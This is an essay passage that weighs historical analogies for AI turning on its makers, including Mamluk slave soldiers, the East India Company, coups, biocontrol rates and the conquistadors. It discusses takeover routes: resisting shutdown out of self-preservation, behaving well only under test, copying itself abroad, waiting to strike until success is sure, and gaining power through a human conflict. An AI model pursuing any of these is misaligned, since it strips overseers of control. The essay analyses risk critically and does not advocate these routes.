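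The older practice of mixing ethnic groups in an army suggests that AI systems from different developers could check one another, though this might not always work. When an Ayyubid prince from Syria invaded Egypt after the coup, some of his own mamluks changed sides during the battle and helped Aybak win. Ibn Wasil attributed this to their sympathy for fellow Turks, although Lev wonders why the prince had not expected it.

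A succession crisis gives an agent an opportunity to turn on its maker, whatever its motives. The equivalent for AI might be a war, a change of leadership at a developer, or a rushed switch from one model to another. Human institutions will always have such moments, so AI could easily get the same opportunity. The opportunity is harmless by itself, though, and many sultans' sons took over without being murdered.

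The decision to rebel for fear of removal can be described without mentioning fear, even though this looks like the most human of the four causes. Turanshah's intended victims were afraid of dying and of losing their land, whereas a computer program need not be afraid of anything. Suppose an officer values keeping his post at 60, ruling at 100 and losing everything at 0, and thinks a coup has a 50% chance of success. The coup is worth 50 to him, so he stays loyal. If he then learns that the new sultan has a 50% chance of purging him, staying is worth only 30, and the coup becomes the better choice even though he is no more ambitious than before.

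The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that had a lasting goal and would achieve less of it if someone shut it down. This is part of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power, resources and survival useful. Developers regularly replace their models, so such a system would always face a threat like the one Turanshah made when drunk.

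The calculation has two weak points when applied to AI. A system may have no goal beyond its current task, in which case it loses nothing by being replaced. The calculation also depends heavily on the chance of success. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that taking over the universe would help a little with almost anything she wants, but is far too difficult to be worth attempting. She grants that it would probably be easier for an advanced AI, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it went from absurd to obviously worthwhile, which nobody has measured.

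A principal can also change the calculation by compensating the agents it removes. If the sultan had offered purged officers a pension worth 45, staying would have been worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 45, or 52.5, and the officer would have remained loyal. It is less clear what would serve as a pension for an AI system.

A fifth possible cause is that training made the mamluks loyal to al-Salih himself rather than to his family. While he lived, serving him and serving the Ayyubids usually called for the same behaviour, much as reaching the coin and reaching its usual location did for the video-game agent. After he died, the two could call for different behaviour. Levanoni writes that the mamluks felt morally justified in killing his son because they were preserving the father's system of government. After defeating the Syrian invasion, they led one of al-Salih's old enemies past his tomb and called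 on their dead master to look.

They also had a political reason to behave this way, since claiming to be his heirs made their rule look legitimate, so it is hard to know how sincere they were. If their loyalty was real, this cause applies to AI better than the others, because it depends on how training works and not on any particular human drive. Developers could try to block it by testing systems in situations where the intended goal and its substitutes would lead to different behavior. But al-Salih could hardly have tested how his soldiers would treat his son after his own death, and developers may have similar trouble testing how an AI would act once people could no longer stop it.

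Rulers also employed government slaves, whom they chose from their household servants. According to Pipes, these men could become powerful administrators and sometimes commanded troops, yet they almost never threatened their masters. He explains that they had no power base apart from the ruler's favour, whereas military slaves had their corps, though many military slaves also served faithfully for long periods. The two groups differed in other ways, so the lack of a power base may not fully explain the government slaves' loyalty. Still, the comparison suggests that AI developers should worry about whether a system can get money, computing power or allies without their approval, as well as about how obedient it seems.

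### Life under the Mamluks

The Mamluks defeated the Mongols in 1260, expelled the crusaders, and made Cairo one of the great cities of the medieval world. Some who compare the Mamluk coup to an AI takeover acknowledge this, and joke that the failure of alignment was lucky for Egypt.

Humphreys (2005) describes the Mamluks as defenders of Egypt and lavish patrons of architecture and literature, but also as tyrants. He notes that scholars still argue over whether the period was one of cultural flowering or stagnation. According to a contemporary official, Aybak used violence to frighten people into paying new taxes. The Ayyubids also taxed and fought, so it is hard to say what they would have done if they had stayed in power.

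Egypt's prosperity shows that a coup by a made agent need not be a disaster for everyone else. The Ayyubids lost their kingdom, but most Egyptians exchanged one foreign ruling class for another. The agents' disposition was bad for their makers, while the outcome for the wider population was mixed.

This is reassuring about AI only if the same reasons would apply to AI. The Mamluks lived on taxes from Egyptian farmers, so they needed the farmers alive and working. They also shared their subjects' religion and need for food, water and peace. An advanced AI might at first depend on people to run its power plants and chip factories, but if machines took over that work, it would no longer have the Mamluks' main practical reason for looking after the population.

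### Companies and states

Companies are made agents too. They can own property, sign contracts and pursue a plan after their founders have died. The East India Company is probably the most dramatic example. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Company hired soldiers to protect its trading posts and later used them in local wars. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it could choose the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men and governed much of India.

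Nobody planned this when the Company was founded in 1600. The directors in London often objected to the cost of new wars, but a letter to India took months, so the Company's officers could start fighting and report it afterwards. Many officers also made private fortunes, which they tended to hide from the directors. This is the principal-agent problem again, and AI agents could make it worse because they may take thousands of actions before a supervisor reads the first report.

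Still, the Company is a weak example of an agent turning on its makers. The people it harmed most were Indians, who had not made it. The Company kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed a large part of the population. Parliament was able to control the Company. When it ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament used the occasion to regulate it. Later laws placed it under a government board and ended its trading monopoly. After the Company's own Indian soldiers, who were also made agents, rebelled, the British state took over its territories in 1858.

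Parliament succeeded partly because the Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain under British law, and most of its senior officers hoped to retire there with their money. The Company could not have fought Britain. Its history is some evidence that makers can regain control of a powerful agent, but doing so took most of a century and did little for the people who suffered in the meantime.

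In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman extends the comparison to states. Drawing on Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an "artificial man" in 1651, he argues that modern societies gave much of their decision-making to artificial agents long before computers. States and companies resemble machines in that they can keep working when the people inside them change. Runciman therefore thinks that AI is less new than it seems, and that much of the danger lies in what states and companies will do with it.

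States have sometimes turned on the people they were supposed to serve. The Khmer Rouge government killed or starved perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. But a small group had captured that state and used it for their own ends, so the case illustrates misuse at least as well as it illustrates a made agent developing its own goals. A destructive AI might likewise be following its own goals or those of someone who controlled it.

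Grace argues against the standard case for AI risk by restating it with companies in place of AI systems. Companies pursue goals because that makes them useful. Their goals are unlikely to match human values, since nobody knows how to write those values down. A company told to maximise revenue may serve people well until it is powerful enough to harm them. Companies can also do far more than any individual, and they tend to gain money and influence. By this reasoning, companies should eventually take control of the future from humans. Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much", because companies cause serious problems but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity.

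One possible reply is that companies consist of people. A company that decided to poison a city would need employees to do it, and many would refuse or tell the police. But this check is uneven. The East India Company's staff kept collecting taxes during a famine, so employees may protect only the people they care about. Companies also act at human speed, and regulators can work at the same pace. An AI system that worked a thousand times faster than its supervisors could do much more before anyone responded.

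Finally, courts can fine a company, freeze its accounts or dissolve it, and a company can own property only because the law allows it. Some companies, though, have enough influence to shape the laws meant to restrain them. Courts have the same powers over an AI developer, but they may be unable to enforce an order against an AI system that has copied itself to computers in other countries.

Grace anticipates such replies. She answers that if these differences explain why companies are safe, the argument about AI has to include them. The claim that powerful agents with imperfect goals will take over would then apply only to agents that don't depend on human workers, outpace their supervisors and can escape the law. This is a fair demand, and it makes the argument more useful, because developers and governments have some control over all three conditions. For example, a company that gave an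 AI agent a small budget and required a person to approve its major decisions would keep some of the checks that apply to its human staff.

Grace's objection is also limited, because no company has ever been more capable than the rest of society combined. The record of companies is therefore little guide to how an agent that capable would behave. She considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

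### Made agents that rarely harm their makers

Most agents that people make never turn on their makers as the Mamluks did. Children, the most familiar case, usually outgrow their parents in strength and sometimes in intelligence, but few attack their parents or seize their property. Humans have evolved a strong tendency to become attached to those who raise them, and the law restrains many of those who don't. Al-Salih also needed his soldiers to remain subordinate for life, whereas parents expect to lose control of their children, and most hope they will become independent and eventually inherit their property.

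AI systems have no inherited tendency to love whoever trained them. Training on human writing and people's judgements might give them something that works like attachment, or only a convincing imitation of it. Even in the first case, children are evidence that a powerful successor can be kind to its makers, not that it will follow their instructions.

Domestic animals are more obedient, partly because of breeding, which can change an animal's temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting those that showed the least fear of people and aggression towards them. Within a few decades many of the foxes were seeking human company and wagging their tails. Like the retriever, the foxes are limited as evidence about AI because they could not have misled the people who selected them.

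The other reason is that animals can't plan a rebellion. A bull weighs many times as much as a farmer and occasionally kills one, but a herd of cattle can't plan together to take over the farm. Advanced AI could plan as well as the farmer, so this limit wouldn't protect us from it, though it may protect us well enough from today's weaker systems.

Armies under civilian control are a better test, because they can plan and have more weapons than the governments they serve. They pose the same problem as the mamluks did, since a government creates an armed body to protect itself and then needs protection from that body. Yet many countries have gone for generations without a coup. Officers in these countries learn that obeying elected leaders is part of their profession. Legislatures control the army's budget, and governments often divide command among several services so that no general controls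 all the troops. Soldiers come from the population they would have to suppress in a coup, and return to it when they retire.

India and Pakistan show that training alone does not explain why some armies seize power and others don't. Both countries formed their armies in 1947 by dividing the army of British India, whose officers had gone through the same academies and served in the same regiments. Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never have. Historians give several reasons, including Pakistan's weaker political parties and its recruitment of a larger share of soldiers from a single province. India's leaders also deliberately reduced the army's political standing and divided its high command. If these explanations are right, the institutions around an army affect whether it seizes power at least as much as its officers' early training does.

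Some of these arrangements could have AI equivalents. Developers can restrict a system's permissions, and a government can avoid relying on a single model. The soldier's ability to refuse is the hardest to reproduce. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of people to follow him, and each has to decide whether to join without knowing what the others will do. Many coups fail because too few soldiers join. Copies of a single AI model might all make the same choice, so an army or police force that replaced its personnel with them could lose this protection, whether the AI or a human commander gave the order to seize power.

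## From striking cases to rates

The Mamluks killed their sultan and India's army has never seized power, but we can't tell from either case how often agents turn on their makers. Nor could we tell from a longer list of coups if its compiler had searched only for coups. Collecting only the cases in which an event happened is called selection on the outcome. To calculate a rate, we need to divide the number of coups by the number of armies that could have staged one, including those that served uneventfully and went unrecorded.

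The same kind of search can mislead people about causes. Suppose every coup on a list followed a ruler's death. The gap in authority would seem to be the cause, but every hereditary monarchy goes through a succession each generation, and the compiler never looked at the successions that passed without a coup.

### A catalogue of precedents

In January 2026 one writer published a catalogue of precedents for AI disaster that is about as thorough as this method allows. It lists thirteen ways an AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. For each, it gives cases from history, business or biology in which, according to the writer, a similar pattern has already done serious harm. There are about a hundred cases in all.

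One of the thirteen dangers is that an AI system trained to raise a score will raise it without doing what the score was supposed to measure. One precedent is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Buyers tested milk for nitrogen to estimate its protein content, so suppliers watered the milk down and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test, but infants who drank formula made from it suffered kidney damage, and some died.

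Another danger is that an AI will behave well only during tests. The catalogue's example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions until the test was over. A third danger is that people will give power to a system they have hired but cannot control. One precedent is the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and auctioned off his throne.

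These cases show that people do exploit the gap between a measure and the thing it measures, and that a test can reward skill at passing tests. The milk case is a fairly good precedent because it shares a cause with AI training, which also rewards a measurable stand-in for what developers want. The Volkswagen case is a little weaker because the engineers intended to cheat and a training procedure has no intentions, so it leaves open whether training would produce the same trick.

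These cases don't show how likely the dangers are, because the catalogue leaves out the car makers that passed emissions tests honestly and the dairies that sold unadulterated milk. The cases can support the writer's claim that worries about AI follow patterns already seen in the world. But the writer also asserts a "significant risk of catastrophe" in each of the thirteen sections, and that claim needs either a rate or a separate argument about AI.

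The ten cases in the section on hired power vary a good deal. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, marched towards Moscow in 2023 and stopped within a day. Carthage's unpaid mercenaries nearly took the city in the third century BC, but Carthage defeated them. Some of the Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Haiti deserted rather than help restore slavery, which most people would now count in their favour. IBM licensed an operating system from Microsoft and lost control of the personal-computer market. Someone counting only employers who lost power for good would keep just a few of the ten.

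Someone could compile an equally long list of cases of loyalty. When soldiers sacked Rome in 1527, most of the pope's Swiss Guard died holding them off while he escaped. The attackers were the emperor Charles V's unpaid troops, who had mutinied, so the same day belongs on both lists. The January catalogue's writer had extensive help from an AI system, which would make either list easy to compile. The catalogue's length is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its case.

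### What one famous case is worth

The usual way to measure how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if another were true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if A is true) ÷ P(evidence, if B is true)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well and should not change anyone's opinion. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of A against B by 10.

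Suppose, for illustration, that 500 regimes in history relied on slave soldiers. The soldiers in each regime had a 1% chance of overthrowing it under a low-risk hypothesis, and a 10% chance under a high-risk one. Then someone points out that the soldiers succeeded in at least one regime, Egypt.

If the risk was low, the chance that all 500 regimes escaped was 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one overthrow was about 99.3%. If the risk was high, the chance that all of them escaped was 0.9⁵⁰⁰, so at least one overthrow was practically certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of high risk is therefore 1 ÷ 0.993, or about 1.007. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would end up giving the high-risk one a probability of 50.2%.

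A full count would settle which hypothesis is right. The low-risk hypothesis predicts about 5 overthrows and the high-risk one about 50, a gap that chance would almost never close. A count of exactly 5 would be roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ times more probable if the risk was low than if it was high.

Even a sample of 20 regimes would be far better evidence than the famous case of the Mamluks, provided nobody chose the regimes for how they ended. Suppose a historian draws 20 of the 500 regimes at random and finds that none fell to its own soldiers. The chance of that is 82% if the risk was low and 12% if it was high, a ratio of nearly 7.

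The example also shows that a list of disasters is stronger evidence of high risk when the compiler had fewer cases to search. Finding ten overthrows among the 500 regimes would be strong evidence, because the chance of ten or more is only about 3% under the low-risk hypothesis. Finding ten among 5,000 regimes would be unsurprising under either hypothesis, since even the low-risk one predicts about 50. The ten cases of hired power in the January catalogue come from more than two thousand years of history, and nobody knows how many armies, guards and contractors there were to choose from.

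Real regimes copied one another's armies and learned from one another's coups, so 500 of them would carry less information than 500 independent trials. That would make a count less decisive, but a single case would still be weak evidence about the rate.

### How long sultans lasted

Years on the throne are easier to count than overthrows, because historians first have to agree on who overthrew whom. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney compared how long rulers reigned in Western Europe and in the Muslim world before 1500. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, an essay on how social scientists use history, singles out their paper for praise. Their data include the uneventful reigns missing from the catalogue, as well as the bloody ones.

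In the eighth century, rulers in the two regions lasted about equally long. After that, Christian kings' reigns grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised their armies. European kings depended on landholding lords who could bargain with them, and the limits the lords won on royal power made politics more stable. Sultans could buy soldiers from abroad instead, so local notables had little to bargain with.

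Rulers had shorter reigns in states that relied on slave soldiers, which appears to support the argument from made agents. But a short reign need not end in a mutiny. A sultan could also be overthrown by his brother or die of plague. Blaydes and Chaney also propose a different cause from the one in the Mamluk story. They attribute the shorter reigns to the weakness of everyone else who might have restrained the ruler, so on their account slave armies could shorten reigns even if the soldiers stayed loyal.

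The two regions also differed in other ways that might explain the result. In the year 1000, most European monarchies elected their kings or passed the crown to the king's eldest brother, and only a few states in Iberia gave it to the eldest son. That practice later spread through much of Europe and may have lengthened reigns whatever kind of army a king had, because rivals gain less by killing a king who has an obvious heir.

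Daniel Steven Smith, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues instead that the cavalry warfare of the steppes favoured ways of choosing a successor that produced good commanders at the expense of long, secure reigns. His article "Storm from the Steppes" draws on data for more than 300 dynasties. Saki summarises it for general readers in *Why Some Old Eurasian Societies Developed Strong Governments and Others Didn't*. If Smith is right, the same wars could have shortened sultans' reigns and given them a reason to buy Turkish horsemen, and the slave armies might have done little to shorten the reigns.

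Historians also dispute whether "feudalism" was ever a single system that a kingdom either had or lacked, so it is harder to say which feature of European kingdoms the data measure.

Reign length is also a poor measure of whether a regime survives. By one count, the Mamluks had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of less than six years each, yet their regime outlived many kingdoms with secure kings and lasted until the Ottomans conquered it. People who fear that humanity will permanently lose control to AI are worried about something closer to the fall of a regime, and Blaydes and Chaney did not count the falls of regimes.

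### Toads and weevils

Organisms that people release to control pests are loosely a kind of made agent, though people usually can't recall them. The best-known example is the cane toad, which Queensland's sugar industry brought from Hawaii in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging its cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned the native predators that tried to eat them.

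The toad is a warning, but it doesn't show how often such releases go wrong. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, worked out a rate for one large group, the organisms released to control weeds. They began with all 512 agents they could identify up to May 2012, nearly all insects. Then they searched the literature for reports of these agents attacking plants other than the target weeds, and graded the harm on a five-step scale.

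"Minimal" harm meant occasional feeding, and "minor" harm meant damage from which the plants recovered. "Moderate" harm impaired the plant's reproduction across a whole population. "Major" and "massive" harm ranged from an obvious impact on the population to the loss of a species. Suckling and Sforza called harm significant only if it was moderate or worse.

| Worst recorded harm to other plants | Agents | Share of the 512 |
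|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, major or massive | 4 | 0.8% |

Comparing the harmful agents with the harmless ones showed what set them apart. All four harmful agents were insects that attacked cacti or thistles, and each harmed plants in the same genus as the weed it was meant to control. One was the cactus moth, famous for suppressing prickly pear in Australia. People later introduced it to the Caribbean, and from there it reached Florida, where it began to threaten one of the rarest plants in North America.

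Another was a weevil released in North America in 1969 to eat the seeds of invasive thistles. Scientists had tested it beforehand and found it safe for crops, which were what people cared about at the time. It then attacked native thistles. Its diet had not changed, but the tests had left out plants that people later came to value. Suckling and Sforza judge that the attacks were foreseeable and that regulators would not allow the release today.

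The rate of harm in the same review depends heavily on the denominator. In 140 cases where an agent attacked a plant it was not meant to attack, there was enough evidence to grade the harm, and it was significant in 11 of them, or about 8%. That is ten times the rate per agent, mainly because it leaves out the 469 agents with no recorded attacks. Someone who read only the reports of attacks would get the higher figure.

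The 0.8% figure has weaknesses too. Sforza worked at a US government laboratory for biological control, so he had a professional interest in the field's reputation. More importantly, he and Suckling concede that most release programmes did little follow-up, so some of the 469 agents may have done harm that nobody looked for. They think a serious decline in a plant population would probably have been noticed. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* (2024) reports that recent reviews also put the share of agents that may have harmed whole populations below 1%. But it also cites another review's argument that further attacks may go undetected or unreported.

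Rough arithmetic shows that undetected harm is the main uncertainty. A later analysis, summarised by EPPO, an intergovernmental plant-health organisation, counted 468 agents up to 2012 instead of 512, which would put the four harmful agents at 0.9%. In New Zealand about 36% of agents never established themselves, and an agent that dies out can do little lasting harm. If the same share of the 512 had failed worldwide, the rate among the survivors would be 1.2%. But if people had noticed only one harmful agent in five, the rate would be about 4% of all releases. Even then, most releases would have done no serious harm to other plants.

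These figures don't give the rate for toads. A cane toad eats almost anything it can swallow, while scientists usually choose weed-control insects because they eat only a few kinds of plant, so the insects' record shouldn't reassure anyone planning to release another toad. A low rate also has to be weighed against the harm each failure does. Four harmful agents in 512 may be acceptable when the alternative is to let invasive weeds spread, but the same rate would be far too high for an accident that could kill everyone.

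### What survivors can observe

Selection can also make the past look safer than it was. If a small state's guards destroyed it and burned its archive, the state may be missing from every list of dynasties, and a count based on those lists would miss the coup. Winners also shape the surviving records, as the chroniclers who made Turanshah look foolish may have done. But sometimes the losers write the record. The January catalogue includes the Saxon mercenaries who turned on the British rulers who had hired them, and the main early source for that case is Gildas, a British monk who thought his own people's rulers were fools.

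The argument from tools has a selection problem too, because it leaves out both the harms that nobody predicted and the warnings that proved right. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would endanger public health. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, and it damaged children's brains. People prevented other disasters by heeding warnings, so those warnings were not false alarms. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them.

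Human extinction raises another difficulty, which philosophers call an observer selection effect. Anyone who asks whether a technology has wiped out humanity will find that none has, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, because otherwise nobody would be there to ask. On this reasoning, our survival so far has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that our technologies are safe.

Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Our survival might likewise be a reason to think that the danger was small. The comparison works best for recent dangers. People alive in 1945 could wonder whether nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity within eighty years, and those who were still alive eighty years later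 had learned something about how great that danger was.

The dispute makes only a modest difference, because eighty years is a short record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear weapons had either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction each year. The chance of surviving eighty years is about 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower one. If survival counts fully as evidence, it therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only about two. If the sceptics are right, we lose that factor of two, which was too small to justify much confidence anyway.

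Observer selection hardly affects the record of smaller disasters. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, which left plenty of survivors to record it. If a new technology had killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, we would know. None has, and people who make the argument from tools can fairly use this as evidence about technology in general.

Whether it is also evidence about extinction depends on how disasters of different sizes are related. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a region with no small earthquakes is probably not about to have a huge one. Advanced AI might not follow that pattern. If a misaligned system expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt to take control, it would have a reason to wait until it could succeed, so there might be no medium-sized disaster first. A less capable system, though, would be more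 likely to misjudge its chances, try too early and fail visibly.

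## How stronger groups and species have treated weaker ones

The argument from unequal power draws on some of the largest disasters on record, including the Spanish conquest of the Americas and the extinction of many large animals. Its historical form has three premises: (1) when a more capable party met a less capable one, the more capable party gained control; (2) it then disregarded the weaker party's interests; and (3) advanced AI would be more capable than humans. The conclusion is that AI would gain control of humanity and disregard our interests.

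Nobody has counted encounters between stronger and weaker groups or species in a way that includes the uneventful ones, so the argument can't establish how often they end in disaster. The known disasters could still help predict how AI would behave if whatever caused them would also be present in AI. The argument also needs a premise about motive, such as Hinton's claim that AI would seek control.

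### Three small armies

The best-known study of whether the more capable party gains control is Kokotajlo's (2020) blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which describes three small European forces that defeated much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. The table gives his figures.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
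|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Mexico, 1519–1521 | Peru, from 1532 | Indian Ocean ports, 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 men and 13 horses at landing | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponent | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Rich port cities and states, some with more cannon than he had |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the final assault | Some of the Inca generals | Local enemies of his opponents |
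| Epidemic | Smallpox, partway through | A plague and a civil war, already under way | None that helped him |

Cortés talked his way into Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, and when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520, but he came back the next year with a mostly Indigenous army and won. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Afonso had the narrower aim of controlling trade for Portugal, so he seized the strategic ports it passed through.

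Kokotajlo credits technology for part of this, since the Europeans had better ships and armour and, in the Americas, the only horses and guns. But he doubts that technology was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the conquerors also relied on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

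He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region, and infighting in its own ranks. An AI would therefore not need miraculous weapons. It might advise one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler of the winning side. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he presented the three men as counterexamples to the idea that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

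Three cases are enough to refute that idea about conquest in general, if Kokotajlo is right about how they happened. They give much weaker support to the premise that the more capable party gains control, partly because the meaning of "more capable" is unclear. On paper the Aztecs were far stronger than Cortés. Kokotajlo infers the Spaniards' cunning largely from their success, but if the winner is counted as the more capable party, the premise is true by definition. Experience is a better explanation, because historians can check who had it without looking at who won.

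### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Matthew Barnett, who later criticized AI risk analogies in general, was among the readers who told Kokotajlo he had underrated disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Aztec and Inca empires, while most Spaniards had some immunity. It probably also killed an Inca emperor and his heir, which would explain the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett thought that if disease was the main cause, the lesson for AI was about engineered pandemics and had little to do with strategy.

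Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso and could not have made enough difference in the Americas. If the Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards by 10,000 to 1 and disease destroyed nine-tenths of their strength, he argued, the odds would still have been 1,000 to 1. Barnett answered that an epidemic weakens a society by more than the share of people it kills, because many of the survivors are sick or hungry and their leaders may be dead. Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

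The order of events partly supports each explanation. Cortés had held the emperor captive for months before smallpox reached the capital, so disease can't explain how he got that far. But he won the war only after the epidemic. In Africa, by contrast, disease worked against the invaders. Malaria and other illnesses killed Europeans so quickly that they controlled little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, despite having the same ships and guns they had used successfully elsewhere.

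Dyck (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books. Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge Indigenous armies, because most of the people who fought the Aztecs were Indigenous too. The Tlaxcalans and others joined Cortés because he was useful to them against an empire they resented. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians under review, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Dyck traces the heroic version of the conquest to William Prescott, an American historian of the 1840s whose history was one of those that had convinced Kokotajlo his original account was right.

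This changes the lesson more than it refutes it. The record fits a small group joining a civil war much better than a small group overpowering an empire. But the Spaniards still ended up in control, and they broke the treaties they had made with their allies. An AI that gained power in the same way would need people who wanted its help against other people. It would probably find many, though each side might also have an AI of its own.

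Kokotajlo also responded to the charge that he had picked only the successes. He said that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period could hardly be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case from the first two before finding Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He also said, wrongly, that the conquistadors did not have many failures. A Macmillan textbook lists Juan Ponce de León, whom Calusa warriors killed in Florida in 1521; Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, whose settlement on the Georgia coast collapsed in 1526; and Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520 and whose own expedition ended in a shipwreck near Galveston in 1528.

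Hernando de Soto's expedition is the most informative failure. According to Macmillan, he landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, a larger force than the one Cortés had brought to Mexico. He fought his way through the south-east for three years, found no empire like Peru's, and died there. He had served under Pizarro, so he had the kind of experience that Kokotajlo credits. He probably failed partly because the region had many separate chiefdoms and no emperor whose capture would make millions of people obey. If that is right, a centralised society is easier to take over than a divided one, which is a reason not to hand most of a country's decisions to one AI system.

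Spanish control also came more slowly than the famous dates suggest. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel, a Maya people, first allied with the Spaniards and then rebelled twice. Dyck notes that Inca forces captured horses and made Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder. Kokotajlo responds that what matters is when the losing side no longer has a realistic chance to throw the invaders out, which can be decades before the last rebellion and full control. This is a sensible measure, but that moment is difficult to date. Ethiopia, for example, had lost ground to Italy by the 1890s, then bought modern rifles and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

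Capable newcomers have sometimes gained control over much larger societies, usually with local help and often with luck, but the record does not show that this generally happens.

### Gorillas and giant birds

The gap between humans and other animals is far larger than the one between Spaniards and Aztecs, and humans' control over other animals is almost complete. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas as an example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Several million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line as well. Gorillas are physically much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do. Russell asks whether humans could keep their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, a question he calls the "gorilla problem".

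Mountain gorillas show that a weaker species can benefit from a stronger one's protection without gaining autonomy. Hunting and the loss of forest had reduced them to a few hundred by the 1980s. Governments and charities then paid for guards and vets, partly because tourists will pay a lot to see gorillas, and there are now more than 1,000. The gorillas had no part in the decision to protect them and could do nothing if people reversed it.

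Most large animals did worse. Mammoths, giant kangaroos, ground sloths and many others died out after people reached their continents. Researchers still argue about how much of this the changing climate caused, especially in North America, where people arrived as the last ice age was ending. Climate is a poor explanation for New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived there around 1300, and within about 150 years they had eaten all nine species of moa, flightless birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. There were probably only a few thousand settlers. (Some writers turn the share of species lost into a probability for humanity, which is a question about reference classes.)

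People rarely drove other species extinct out of malice. The settlers who hunted New Zealand's moa wanted food, and presumably none of them intended to exterminate the birds. Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, also disappeared, probably because people had killed off the moa it ate. The killing of the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator in Tasmania, came closer to hostility, but the motive was still to protect sheep. Farmers blamed thylacines for killing their sheep, and from 1888 the colony's government paid a bounty on more than 2,000 of them.

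The conquest of the Americas was cruel and included massacres and sexual violence, but the conquistadors mostly came for wealth. They needed people to mine silver and grow food, so they had a reason to keep them alive, though little reason to treat them well. They did not plan the epidemics, which killed far more people than their soldiers did.

Chickens have also become numerous by being useful to people, without benefiting much otherwise. More than 20 billion are alive at any time because people like to eat them, and most live only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. So AI might need people, as the Mamluks needed farmers, and still treat them badly.

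An AI could do harm in these ways without hating anyone. Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI might be indifferent to people and have another use for the atoms they are made of. In a less exotic case, an AI might build power stations and factories wherever they ran best, much as people clear a forest without thinking about the beetles in it. This would require an AI with a large project, a great deal of power, and no strong concern for the people in the way. The history of other species shows that these conditions are dangerous together, but it can't show whether AI would meet them.

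AI developers also have an important advantage that gorillas never had over humans. While an AI system is still weaker than its developers, they can design, test and retrain it, and shut it down if they dislike it. The gorilla problem is a good description of the position people would be in if they failed to use that advantage.

### When the strong held back

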